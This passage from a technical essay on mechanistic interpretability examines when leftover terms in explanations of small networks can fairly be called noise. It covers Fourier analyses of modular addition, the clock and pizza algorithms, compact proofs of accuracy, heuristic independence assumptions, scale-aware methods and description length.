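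"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" used the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves, to find out what the network had learned. The network needed only a few waves, which was informative because the transform can rewrite any table exactly if it uses enough of them. Five "key frequencies" (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) accounted for nearly everything in the later layers. A weighted sum of five cosine scores, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities.

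When the researchers removed all Fourier components except the key frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. The leftover components therefore slightly harmed the finished network's predictions, so it was reasonable to call them noise when explaining those predictions. The improvement was small in absolute terms, however, because the network already typically gave the right answer a probability above 99.9999%.

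Nanda and colleagues turned these removals into two measures that they could apply throughout training:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the logits contain only the key frequencies and a constant.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits contain everything except the key frequencies.

During the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network could answer its training pairs without the key frequencies, so the other components must have held the memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The network was switching to the general method before its accuracy on new pairs improved. Test loss dropped only later, when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed most of the memorised solution.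 The leftover components could be removed without harm at the end of training, but near the beginning the network needed them to answer its training pairs.

The result for the finished network does not hold for all closely related tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports a restricted loss of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for modular addition but 0.71 for modular subtraction, which corresponds to a typical probability of 49% for the right answer. Some frequencies below the threshold for a key frequency still affected the subtraction network's predictions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a helpful control for such tests, comparing the effect of removing the highest-ranked frequencies with that of removing the same number chosen at random.

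### What the waves did not explain

Sums of waves were the analysts' model class. They describe what enters the MLP, which is mostly separate waves in a and b, and what leaves it, which includes waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues related the two with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

This identity requires multiplication, but a ReLU neuron does not multiply its inputs. The researchers fitted each neuron's activation with a polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explained more than 85% of the variance, and replacing all 433 with their fitted versions raised the loss by only 3%. Although the polynomials fit well, they do not explain how a layer of ReLUs produces the products in the identity.

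### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network could use similar waves in a different algorithm. For addition modulo 59, they compared a standard transformer with one whose attention always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles.

They called the algorithm that Nanda's team had described the "clock". It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, and its score is cos(w(a + b − c)). Their new algorithm, the "pizza", averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, and its angle is half the required sum or directly opposite. Doubling that angle gives the right direction in either case, so the score is

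|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a problem when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. When p is prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the scores for nearly opposite ones are close to zero. Networks can reduce the problem by combining several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

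The clock and pizza algorithms both involve circles and a few frequencies, and both give the right answer the highest score, so these features could not show which algorithm a network used. For single circles in the constant-attention network, the clock formula was wrong but still explained about 75% of the variance in the logits, compared with 99% for the pizza formula. An analyst who tried only the clock formula could have dismissed the other 25% as noise, although it depended systematically on a − b.

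The researchers used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the representations of the two input numbers, a and b. The responses are the same in the pizza algorithm because the network averages the two representations. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the standard one. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network, where a − b largely determined the logit, and 0.85 for the standard one.

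This comparison excluded most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met their criterion for circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study.

### Why checking every input compresses nothing

Zhong's team ran the MLP on every pair of inputs to establish that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues object in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) that this treats the MLP as a black box. A list of its outputs for all 3,481 pairs is the function written out in full, and the list for a network that had memorised every answer would be just as long.

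They instead judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to verify the MLP's behaviour on all inputs. This measure was first tried on networks that find the largest of several numbers. Checking every input pair takes work proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights, which is about 228 million operations for a 128 by 512 weight matrix. They aimed for work proportional to the number of inputs plus the number of weights, or about 69,000 operations. To reach that, an explanation has to use something the MLP does the same way for many inputs.

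### From a sum over neurons to an integral

Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention, in which each neuron responded mainly to one frequency. This let the researchers analyse one frequency at a time. Neurons with the same frequency differ mainly in their phase φᵢ, the amount by which neuron i's wave is shifted.

1. The neuron's input is the average of cos(wa + φᵢ) and cos(wb + φᵢ). By a standard identity, this equals cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(s + φᵢ), where s = w(a + b)/2.
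2. The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron with this frequency. If it is positive, it can move outside the ReLU, which leaves cos(w(a − b)/2) · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)).
3. The weight from the neuron to answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φᵢ). The output phase is twice the input phase, a pattern that the researchers found in the trained weights.
4. Without the common factor, the neurons' total contribution to answer c is the sum of vᵢ · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(wc + 2φᵢ), where vᵢ is the strength of neuron i.
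5. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Each term therefore resembles the area of a thin rectangle of width vᵢ, and the sum approximates the area under a curve, which is the integral of ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) for φ from −π to π.
6. Let θ = s + φ and D = w(a + b − c). The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − D), which equals cos D cos 2θ + sin D sin 2θ. The term with sin 2θ integrates to zero, because its values at θ and −θ cancel.
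7. ReLU(cos θ) is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2. The integral is therefore cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over that range, which is 2/3.

The result is (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)). If the common factor in step 2 is negative, the ReLU keeps the other half of the wave. That shifts θ by half a turn and 2θ by a full turn, so the integral stays the same. Restoring the factor's absolute value gives the pizza formula. The layer can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because its output phases are twice its input phases.

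In a small example, the approximation improves as the number of neurons grows. Suppose a + b and c are both 0, and the neurons have equal strengths and evenly spaced phases, starting at zero. The integral is 0.667. Eight neurons give 0.785, twelve give 0.715 and twenty-four give 0.678, so the error falls from 18% to 7% and then 2%. This is the ordinary error of approximating the area under a curve with rectangles, and anyone who knows the phases and strengths can calculate it.

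### How good is the approximation?

The researchers ran every input through the main network, which had four key frequencies, and found average errors of 3% to 5%. They also calculated an upper limit on the error without running every input. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve's value at any point differs from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance between that point and the one where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these differences, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, gives limits of 48% to 70%.

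The limits on the error are somewhat informative, since assuming that the MLP contributed nothing would give an error of 100%, but they are more than ten times the actual errors. Neurons are spaced too densely in some places and too sparsely in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so the gap reflects something their explanation still lacks.

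The explanation also fitted some networks better than others. The researchers trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them, every neuron they checked had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. They calculated errors only for these 100, and all the measured errors were below 10% in 82% of the network-frequency pairs.

### What the smaller waves were doing

The integral predicts pizza logits, but the network's actual logits looked more like those of a clock. The clock formula fit them with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula, even though the network's constant attention ruled out the multiplication that attention was supposed to perform in a clock.

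To find the source of the difference, the researchers wrote ReLU(x) as |x|/2 + x/2. The logits from the absolute-value part alone matched the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.99. (The error figures in the previous subsection are also for this part.) The difference therefore came from the x/2 part, which had seemed unimportant because its main wave integrates to zero.

For most neurons, the main frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the input. The largest wave in the remainder almost always had exactly twice the main frequency, and its phase was about 2φᵢ + π. Because x/2 is linear, different waves pass through it separately. The main wave cancels when summed over the neurons, but the doubled wave matches the output weights and does not cancel. It adds a multiple of

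−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This helps most where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Suppose the new term has 0.3 times the weight of the pizza term. The combined multiplier of cos(w(a + b − c)) is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 0.3 cos(w(a − b)). It is 0.7 when the two numbers are equal, 0.71 when they are a quarter of a turn apart, and 0.3 when they are half a turn apart, where the pizza term alone would give zero. The multiplier depends less on a − b than it would with the pizza term alone, so the logits are more like those of the clock algorithm.

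Zhong and colleagues had seen a correction with the same formula in their own network, where they called the extra circles "accompanying pizzas". They concluded that these circles did not significantly affect the final predictions, because the three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit, so the margin between the right answer and the others could change without affecting it.

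The search could continue into smaller waves. In one case, the third-largest wave also had a regular phase, but the researchers found no pattern in the fourth. They also have not bounded some of the other terms, including the MLP's biases and the connection that bypasses the MLP, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the logits of most networks. These terms shouldn't be ignored just because they are small, since the doubled waves were also small.

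### Do the networks share one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single out one number. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

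This account covers both the clock and pizza algorithms because it leaves out how the network calculates the waves, which is where the two differ. McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies in first-layer neurons became rarer as networks grew wider. Wide networks may therefore need less of the correction that Yip's team found, but that does not mean the secondary waves in narrower networks are noise.

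Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject the distinction between the clock and the pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to all first-layer neurons that shared a frequency, including those in networks published by Zhong's team. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, the inputs formed the same disc, and two principal components explained more than 99% of their variance. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

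Their theorem assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. That assumption rules out the clock algorithm, so the conclusion depends on how well the assumption fits trained networks. It fits the first layer closely. But the two networks in the 2023 comparison had very different gradient symmetricity, and networks whose first layers share this form may still differ in the rest of their computation.

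In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim a "full mechanistic interpretation" of two-layer networks. They too found doubled output phases and evenly spread input phases. They describe each neuron's signal as noisy and show that the noise cancels across neurons, much as the sin 2θ term does in step 6. The noise cancels only because of how the phases are arranged.

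Some of this noise also remains. The main theory replaces the ReLU with squaring, and He and colleagues call the resulting function a "flawed indicator" of the right answer. If the squared waves cover all frequencies equally, their sum has a peak at a + b and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The right answer still has the highest score, but the wrong answers do not all have the same score.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of ReLU neurons with random phases answers correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows, if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. A very wide network therefore doesn't need evenly spaced phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that neurons also settle on single frequencies with aligned phases in a generalised form of modular addition.

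### What carries over to language models

The analysts had a great advantage because they already knew that waves turn modular addition into rotation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach to other group operations, notes that Fourier transforms are "specific to the modular addition task". For most of what a language model does, researchers have no comparable theory for choosing which variables to try, and they can't check the result on every possible input.

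The integral method also needs a way to order the neurons so that responses change gradually from one neuron to the next on every input. The phase provides this order in modular addition, but a layer of a language model may have no such variable. Yip and colleagues say that their approach takes much labour and mathematical exploration, and would need automated tools to be practical elsewhere. They expect it to be most useful for problems that already rely heavily on Fourier transforms, such as signal processing. Nanda and colleagues likewise warn that their two loss measures are specific to small networks on one task.

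Parts of the algorithm may have counterparts in language models that use circles to calculate with days and months. But Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons seem to follow many partial rules, so an analyst who looked only for waves in such a model might find some but miss most of the computation.

The way researchers tested their explanations is easier to transfer. The clock formula looked adequate until they compared it with a rival, and they found the doubled waves by investigating a mismatch between the predicted and actual logits. Analysts of language models can make both kinds of check without knowing the right answer in advance.

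Removing the remainder improved the modular addition network that Nanda's team studied, but researchers should not expect it to improve a language model. A few waves can express an exact solution to modular addition, and no solution of this kind is known for predicting text.

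## What would justify treating the remainder as noise?

Even in modular addition networks, researchers stopped before explaining every small wave. A language model has far more leftover terms than anyone could investigate one by one, so analysts have to ignore some of them and need a reason to think this is safe.

One possible justification is a worst-case bound, a proof that the remainder would have a limited effect even if all of it opposed the explained part. A weaker justification is an average-case assumption that the leftover terms are unrelated and mostly cancel. The third is a separation of scales, where fine details can vary without changing the large-scale behaviour the analyst wants to explain.

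### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to obtain worst-case bounds for 151 small transformers. Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The networks' average accuracy on the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences was 0.9992.

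The networks solve the task with a head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one lower. For the sequence 50, 49, 20, 3, it gives just over three quarters of its attention to 50 and almost all the rest to 49. It then copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores, so 50 gets the highest score.

By ordinary standards, everything else in these networks is noise. For example, the order of the numbers slightly influences attention, but setting this influence to zero left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.9993. The last number in the sequence also affects the output through a "direct path" that bypasses the head, but this path contributes very little.

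Zeroing a component tests only one replacement value. To get a guarantee, Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whichever values would hurt performance most. If the network would still give the right answer with those values, it would do so with any others those parts could take.

Their proofs combine this idea with a calculation on the network's weights. A theorem guarantees that the result is never higher than the network's true accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The longest proof runs the network on every sequence, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy.

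A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. The researchers check only sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number, and they assume the least favourable order. If the network is right on all the relevant sequences of this kind, it must also be right on sequences that mix several smaller numbers. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million) and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9531.

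To shorten the proof further, the researchers stop tracking which smaller numbers a sequence contains. They group sequences whose other numbers are all at least a certain distance below the largest, typically between one and five. For each group, they combine the worst values that could occur anywhere in it. If the network would still be right with these values, they count the whole group as correct. Otherwise, they count it as wrong. This lowers the guarantee to 0.702.

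Part of this loss comes from combining worst-case values that can never occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds a number between 0 and 10 to a score, and another part always subtracts the same number. The total is always zero. An analyst who considers the two parts separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10, for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. Without that step, the guarantee would have been 0.349 instead of 0.702.

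The shortest proofs also replace the attention scores and the direct path with low-rank approximations, which keep a few main components as PCA does, and then bound the error. The result depends heavily on how the researchers bound this error.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
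| Group sequences by distance from the largest number | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Add low-rank approximations, with the better error bounds | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Add low-rank approximations, with singular values alone | 2²² | 0.0000034 |

The last figure corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The proof guaranteed almost nothing, even though the networks were as accurate as before.

### How small errors ruin a bound

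A singular value measures the size of one component of a matrix, and the largest one limits how much the matrix can stretch any vector. Singular values are therefore a natural way to bound an error, but they don't show which directions the error affects or whether those directions matter to the task.

Most of the collapse in the table came from the direct path, even though it hardly affects the networks' answers. When the researchers used singular values alone for just the attention scores, the guarantee was 0.284.

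The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head could attend to. The table's largest singular value was about 620 times the second largest, so the main component accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of the table's squared entries. A share that high would normally be enough to justify treating the remainder as noise.

The network computes the scores in this table by multiplying four learned matrices, and never stores the table itself. A short proof has to avoid multiplying the matrices out in full, so Gross and colleagues separate each one into one or two main components and a remainder. They then need to bound the product of the four remainders.

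An example shows why this is hard. Suppose one matrix stretches vectors by a factor of 4 from east to west and shrinks them to a tenth from north to south, and a second matrix does the same with the directions swapped. Applied one after the other, they shrink every vector to 0.4 of its length. Someone who knew only the largest stretch of each matrix could conclude only that the two together stretch vectors by at most a factor of 16.

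For one of their networks, the researchers compared several ways of bounding the error, measured as the largest difference it could make between two numbers' attention scores. The real scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 6.9 in the same units, so the last column divides each bound by 6.9.

| How the researchers calculate or limit the error | Largest difference | Steps between consecutive numbers |
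|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices (true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best method that avoids multiplying all four | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest singular values of the separate matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Fastest method that tracks differences within rows | 97 | 14 |
| Total size of each separate matrix | 2,732 | 396 |

The true error is too small to reverse the order of two consecutive numbers. A limit of 396 steps on that error is useless, because even the two numbers furthest apart, 0 and 63, are only 63 steps apart.

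Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. Each remainder is small, but they know of no short explanation for why the remainders don't reinforce one another, so a short proof has to allow for the possibility that they do. They suspect that no such explanation exists for many networks. If so, an analyst could be right that the remainder is harmless but unable to prove it without calculating its full effect.

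### What a guarantee is worth

Researchers can use the guarantee to compare interpretations, because unexplained terms weaken it. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was generally better for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single component, although even in the clearest case this closeness explained only 41% of the variation. The researchers also couldn't shorten the part of the proofs about copying, apparently because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

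*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to a generalised form of modular addition. Its interpretation gave shorter proofs of better guarantees than earlier interpretations, which supports the paper's claim that the earlier ones were incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also describes compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is, whatever method produced it.

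But a guaranteed accuracy of 0.9531 still leaves almost 800,000 sequences on which the network might be wrong. The proof assumes the worst about the unexplained parts, but it averages over inputs. Someone worried about one rare input would need a guarantee for that input.

Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is having to write the proofs by hand. It suggests starting from crosscoders, SAE variants that share features across layers, because their descriptions are easier to turn into proofs.

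### Assuming that errors are unrelated

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The main proposal for doing this comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their rule is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In symbols, the default is

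E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y],

where E stands for the average.

Suppose someone wants to estimate how often a whole number is divisible by both 4 and 6. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so the person multiplies the two and gets a default estimate of 1/24. Then the person notices that every multiple of 4 is even, so it needs only a factor of 3 to be divisible by 6. The revised estimate is 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12, which is correct. The first estimate was reasonable given what the person knew, but it was half the true value.

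Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about questions they can't settle. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Tao used the principle in 2012 to argue that the ABC conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is plausible. Erdős and Ulam published a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, decades before anyone proved it.

The size of the total error from a network's leftover terms depends heavily on whether those terms are independent and average zero. Suppose an output contains n errors, each either +e or −e. If they all have the same sign, the total error has size ne. If they are independent and average zero, the product of any two different errors also averages zero, so only the squares of the individual errors contribute to the average of the squared total. Each square is e², so that average is ne², and the typical total is √n · e.

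Ten thousand errors of size 0.01 add up to 100 if they are aligned, but typically to about 1 if they are independent. A worst-case bound has to allow for 100, while an analyst who assumes independence might reasonably call the errors noise.

However, this estimate is sensitive to even weak correlations between errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the typical total is about 10, instead of the 1 predicted by independence. An analyst who checked one pair at a time would probably miss such a weak correlation and could mistake the remainder for noise.

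An experiment by Gross and colleagues shows how well the assumption works in one of their networks. The entries in the four remainder matrices had an almost bell-shaped distribution. The researchers replaced them with random draws from that distribution, multiplied the matrices and measured the largest difference in attention scores. Over 100 repetitions, that difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

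Random draws gave a much better estimate than any of the worst-case limits, but the true value, 1.85, was still about four standard deviations above that estimate. The remainder had some structure despite its bell-shaped distribution, since its errors were largest when the numbers involved were large. Gross and colleagues suggest that the network can tolerate these larger errors because the largest number in a sequence usually exceeds the next largest by more when it is high.

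Average-case arguments about trained networks typically have this weakness. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the same loss, so errors may be related for many reasons. The relationship sometimes helps the network, for instance by making errors cancel or confining them to places where they do little harm, but an analyst can't assume it will help on inputs unlike the training data.

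The presumption also needs rules about which arguments count. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns an estimate. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, the estimate can change when new arguments are added. They leave open whether any algorithm can accept all the intuitively sound arguments and reject the misleading ones.

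Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose a further condition. If Y is the quantity to estimate and π the set of arguments, the estimator G should satisfy

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

An estimator's error shouldn't be predictable from its inputs. Researchers who test residuals apply a similar standard. For example, Engels and colleagues used linear regressions to predict part of the SAE error, which gave a reason to stop treating that part as noise.

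The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which developed the idea and also funded the work on compact proofs, lists understanding neural networks among the idea's potential uses. But a heuristic estimator for large networks doesn't exist yet, so analysts apply the presumption of independence by judgement.

### Separating large scales from small ones

Physicists can often explain why the details they ignore don't matter, which is a better reason to ignore them than a lack of evidence that they do. For example, an engineer can calculate how a bridge will bend without knowing the position of any atom, and physicists can explain why the atoms' individual movements don't affect the result.

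Coarse-graining removes such details. It replaces many variables with fewer, for example by averaging neighbouring values. Suppose a long row of sensors measures a temperature that is 0.1 degrees above normal everywhere, and each reading also has an independent random fluctuation of about 1 degree. Averaging the readings in blocks of four halves the fluctuation but leaves the 0.1-degree shift unchanged. Averaging those averages in blocks of four halves the fluctuation again. After four rounds, it is about 0.06 degrees, which is smaller than the shift.

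The shift was initially ten times smaller than the fluctuations, so an analyst who ranked the two by size would have discarded the shift. Physicists instead call a quantity relevant if its influence grows as the description becomes coarser, and irrelevant if its influence shrinks. Renormalization, which Bradde and Bialek adapted to study principal components, is a family of methods for determining which quantities are relevant.

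In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose building interpretability tools on this idea. They want to show that changes confined to the irrelevant part of a network can't change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. The analyst has to choose the behaviour and the acceptable error first, because a detail that is irrelevant to one behaviour may be crucial to another.

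This proposal would bound the effect of the ignored details, which a presumption of independence does not do. The bound might be small enough to be useful because it would use knowledge of how the details combine, unlike a bound based on singular values. The proposal also allows for a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, which Greenspan and colleagues consider easier to achieve.

Training sets an implicit cutoff, because the network has limited resources and can learn the structure of its data only down to a certain level of detail. An analyst sets an explicit cutoff by choosing, for example, how many principal components to keep or how many latents an SAE should have.

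The analyst's explicit cutoff between structure and noise need not match the network's implicit one. Suppose a network distinguishes between individual scientists, but an analyst trains a small SAE with a single latent for "scientist". The differences between Einstein and Turing go into the residual, although the network learned them. A larger SAE might split the latent into separate scientists. If the analyst keeps enlarging the dictionary, it may eventually divide activations according to distinctions the network does not make. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the explicit cutoff may be coarser than the implicit one but should never be finer.

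This clarifies the claim that a residual is noise. Details below the implicit cutoff are ones the network never learned to use. Details between the two cutoffs are real structure that the analyst chose to leave out, and calling them noise would be misleading even if the choice was sensible.

Finding the implicit cutoff is harder. Greenspan and colleagues take sudden drops in lists of eigenvalues, and directions in which activations vary very little, as signs that a network treats many directions as irrelevant. But a cutoff based on variance alone could exclude features that matter, such as the hard feature in the two-output network that Lampinen and colleagues trained.

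Physical systems also have a natural notion of distance, and particles mostly affect their neighbours, which helps physicists prove that the effects of small-scale details stay small. In a transformer, however, attention can connect the first word of a text directly to the last. Distance could instead mean similarity between activations or closeness in some hierarchy of concepts, but researchers don't know which choice, if any, would let the physicists' reasoning apply to transformers.

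The clearest parallel so far is in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Adding noise to a picture hides its textures first and its overall composition last, and the model restores them in the opposite order, so the noise level acts as a scale. Greenspan and colleagues warn that the match with physics isn't exact even here. In language models, they see several candidate scales, such as the length of text over which something stays constant, but no established way to combine them.

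Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no new experiments. It calls for a toy model for studying how features combine across scales, and then for a general tool to replace SAEs. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work only in special cases, may cost too much to run on the largest models, and may give weaker guarantees in realistic settings.

They also describe a way the approach could fail even if the scales are right. Physicists call a quantity "dangerously irrelevant" if it shrinks as the description becomes coarser but still affects the large-scale result. A neural network might contain something similar, such as a weak feature that decides the answer whenever two stronger ones are evenly balanced. Discarding the weak feature would look safe in most tests.

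### Noise that superposition creates

A preliminary experiment that Vaintrob described in January 2026 comes closer to justifying the word "noise". It concerns weights rather than activations and shows how a network can acquire almost random details that don't come from its data.

Vaintrob, who also co-wrote the scale-aware proposal, worked on the experiment with Lucas Teixeira. They trained a network with one hidden layer to remove noise from lists of 3,072 numbers. In each original list, two or three numbers were 1 and the rest were 0. The researchers added a little random noise to every number, and the network had to return the original list. Since they could generate as many lists as they wanted, an unlucky sample of training data couldn't have affected the weights.

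The hidden layer had only 1,024 units, so the network had to use superposition. For comparison, the researchers trained a second network with the same total number of weights but more hidden units than list entries, which made superposition unnecessary. Its weights settled on five values, apart from tiny numerical errors. The first network's weights formed similar clusters but were scattered almost at random within each one.

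Vaintrob explains the difference by what physicists call frustration. In a simple example, three magnets sit at the corners of a triangle. Each can point up or down and tends to point the opposite way from its neighbours. If the first points up and the second down, the third must match one of them. No arrangement makes all three pairs opposite, and six of the eight possible arrangements are equally good, with two opposite pairs each. A large grid of such triangles has an enormous number of equally good arrangements, most of which look disordered.

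Superposition creates a similar conflict. Each of the 3,072 features would interfere least with the others if its direction were perpendicular to all of theirs, but a layer with 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 perpendicular directions. According to Vaintrob, the scatter in the weights then arises in three steps:

1. Early in training, each weight between a feature and a hidden unit moves close to one of three values, which are zero and roughly plus or minus 1.5.
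2. Because the features' requirements conflict, a huge number of patterns of these values are almost equally good. The pattern that the network learns looks like a random choice among them.
3. In a random pattern, some features happen to overlap more than others. Each weight shifts slightly in response to these overlaps. The shift is the sum of many small influences, so it should follow a bell curve across the weights.

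An analyst could therefore describe the weights by three cluster centres, the probability of each and the spread around them. The residual, each weight's distance from its centre, would have a known cause and a short statistical description. That is much stronger support for calling it noise than a failed search for patterns.

The residual is fixed once training ends, but physicists often treat fixed things as random when only their statistics matter. For example, they may describe a rough sea floor statistically to study how waves behave over it, even though the floor hardly changes from year to year.

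But a statistical description doesn't make the residual irrelevant to the network's performance. Training moved the weights away from the cluster centres because doing so reduced the loss, so moving them back would probably make the network slightly worse. Vaintrob doesn't report how much worse, or what replacing the shifts with new random ones of the same size would do to the loss. If the loss stayed the same, the statistical description would be enough to account for performance, but a rise would mean that the network depends on the particular shifts, which compensate for particular overlaps.

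The theory also doesn't fit perfectly. The weights around zero roughly followed a bell curve, but the outer clusters seemed to contain further structure, possibly two types of weight. Vaintrob thinks the theory misses something subtle and that the network may be too small for the theory's predictions to be accurate. He chose an unusual activation function and loss to make the theory manageable. With more common choices, the clusters were less tidy and some weights depended on one another.

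Vaintrob considers this kind of noise partly good news for interpretability. In physics, large and small scales are often more independent in systems with unavoidable noise, and a separation of scales requires that independence. The experiment doesn't test whether this is also true of neural networks. Its features were all equally important and unrelated to one another, unlike those of a language model. Vaintrob plans to study features that differ in importance or tend to occur together.

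## Which methods depend less on a model chosen in advance?

An analyst who can't yet justify treating the residual as noise can still avoid committing to a single model class, for example by fitting several and comparing them on a common scale. R² is a poor scale for this because it ignores how complicated each fitted model is. Description length accounts for complexity. It is the number of bits needed to write down a model plus the number needed to write down its errors, which together are enough to reconstruct the data. The minimum description length principle favours the model with the smallest total.

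### Counting errors in bits

The two-bit unit from the first section outputs 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for its four inputs. Suppose the inputs are equally common, and a sender has to tell a receiver, who already knows the inputs, what the unit outputs for each one. Writing down any number takes 10 bits.

AND is one of 16 boolean functions of two bits, so naming it takes 4 bits. Its errors are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and stating the two nonzero sizes takes another 20 bits. The sender can then use 1 bit for each zero error and 2 bits for each of the others, an average of 1.5 bits per input. The additive regression requires three numbers, a fourth for the size of its error (0.15), and 1 bit per input for the error's sign. The formula with an interaction term requires four numbers, including the constant, and has no errors.

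| Explanation | Bits for the explanation and error sizes | Error bits per input | Total for 8 inputs | Total for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 24 | 1.5 | 36 | 174 |
| Additive regression | 40 | 1 | 48 | 140 |
| Formula with interaction | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With 8 inputs, AND has the shortest total. With 100, the longer formula's total is much shorter, because AND's errors take more bits to encode than the formula's extra numbers. However, the longer formula takes 40 bits, the same as a plain list of the unit's four possible outputs, so it compresses nothing.

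The analyst still has to choose which families to try and how to count the bits needed to describe them. If each number took 100 bits, AND would have the shorter description even with 100 inputs, at 354 bits against 400. The analyst also has to decide how precisely to reproduce the data, because sending a network's activations to the last decimal place would use most of the bits on digits that nobody needs. If none of the families captures a pattern, the bits needed to describe it remain in the errors.

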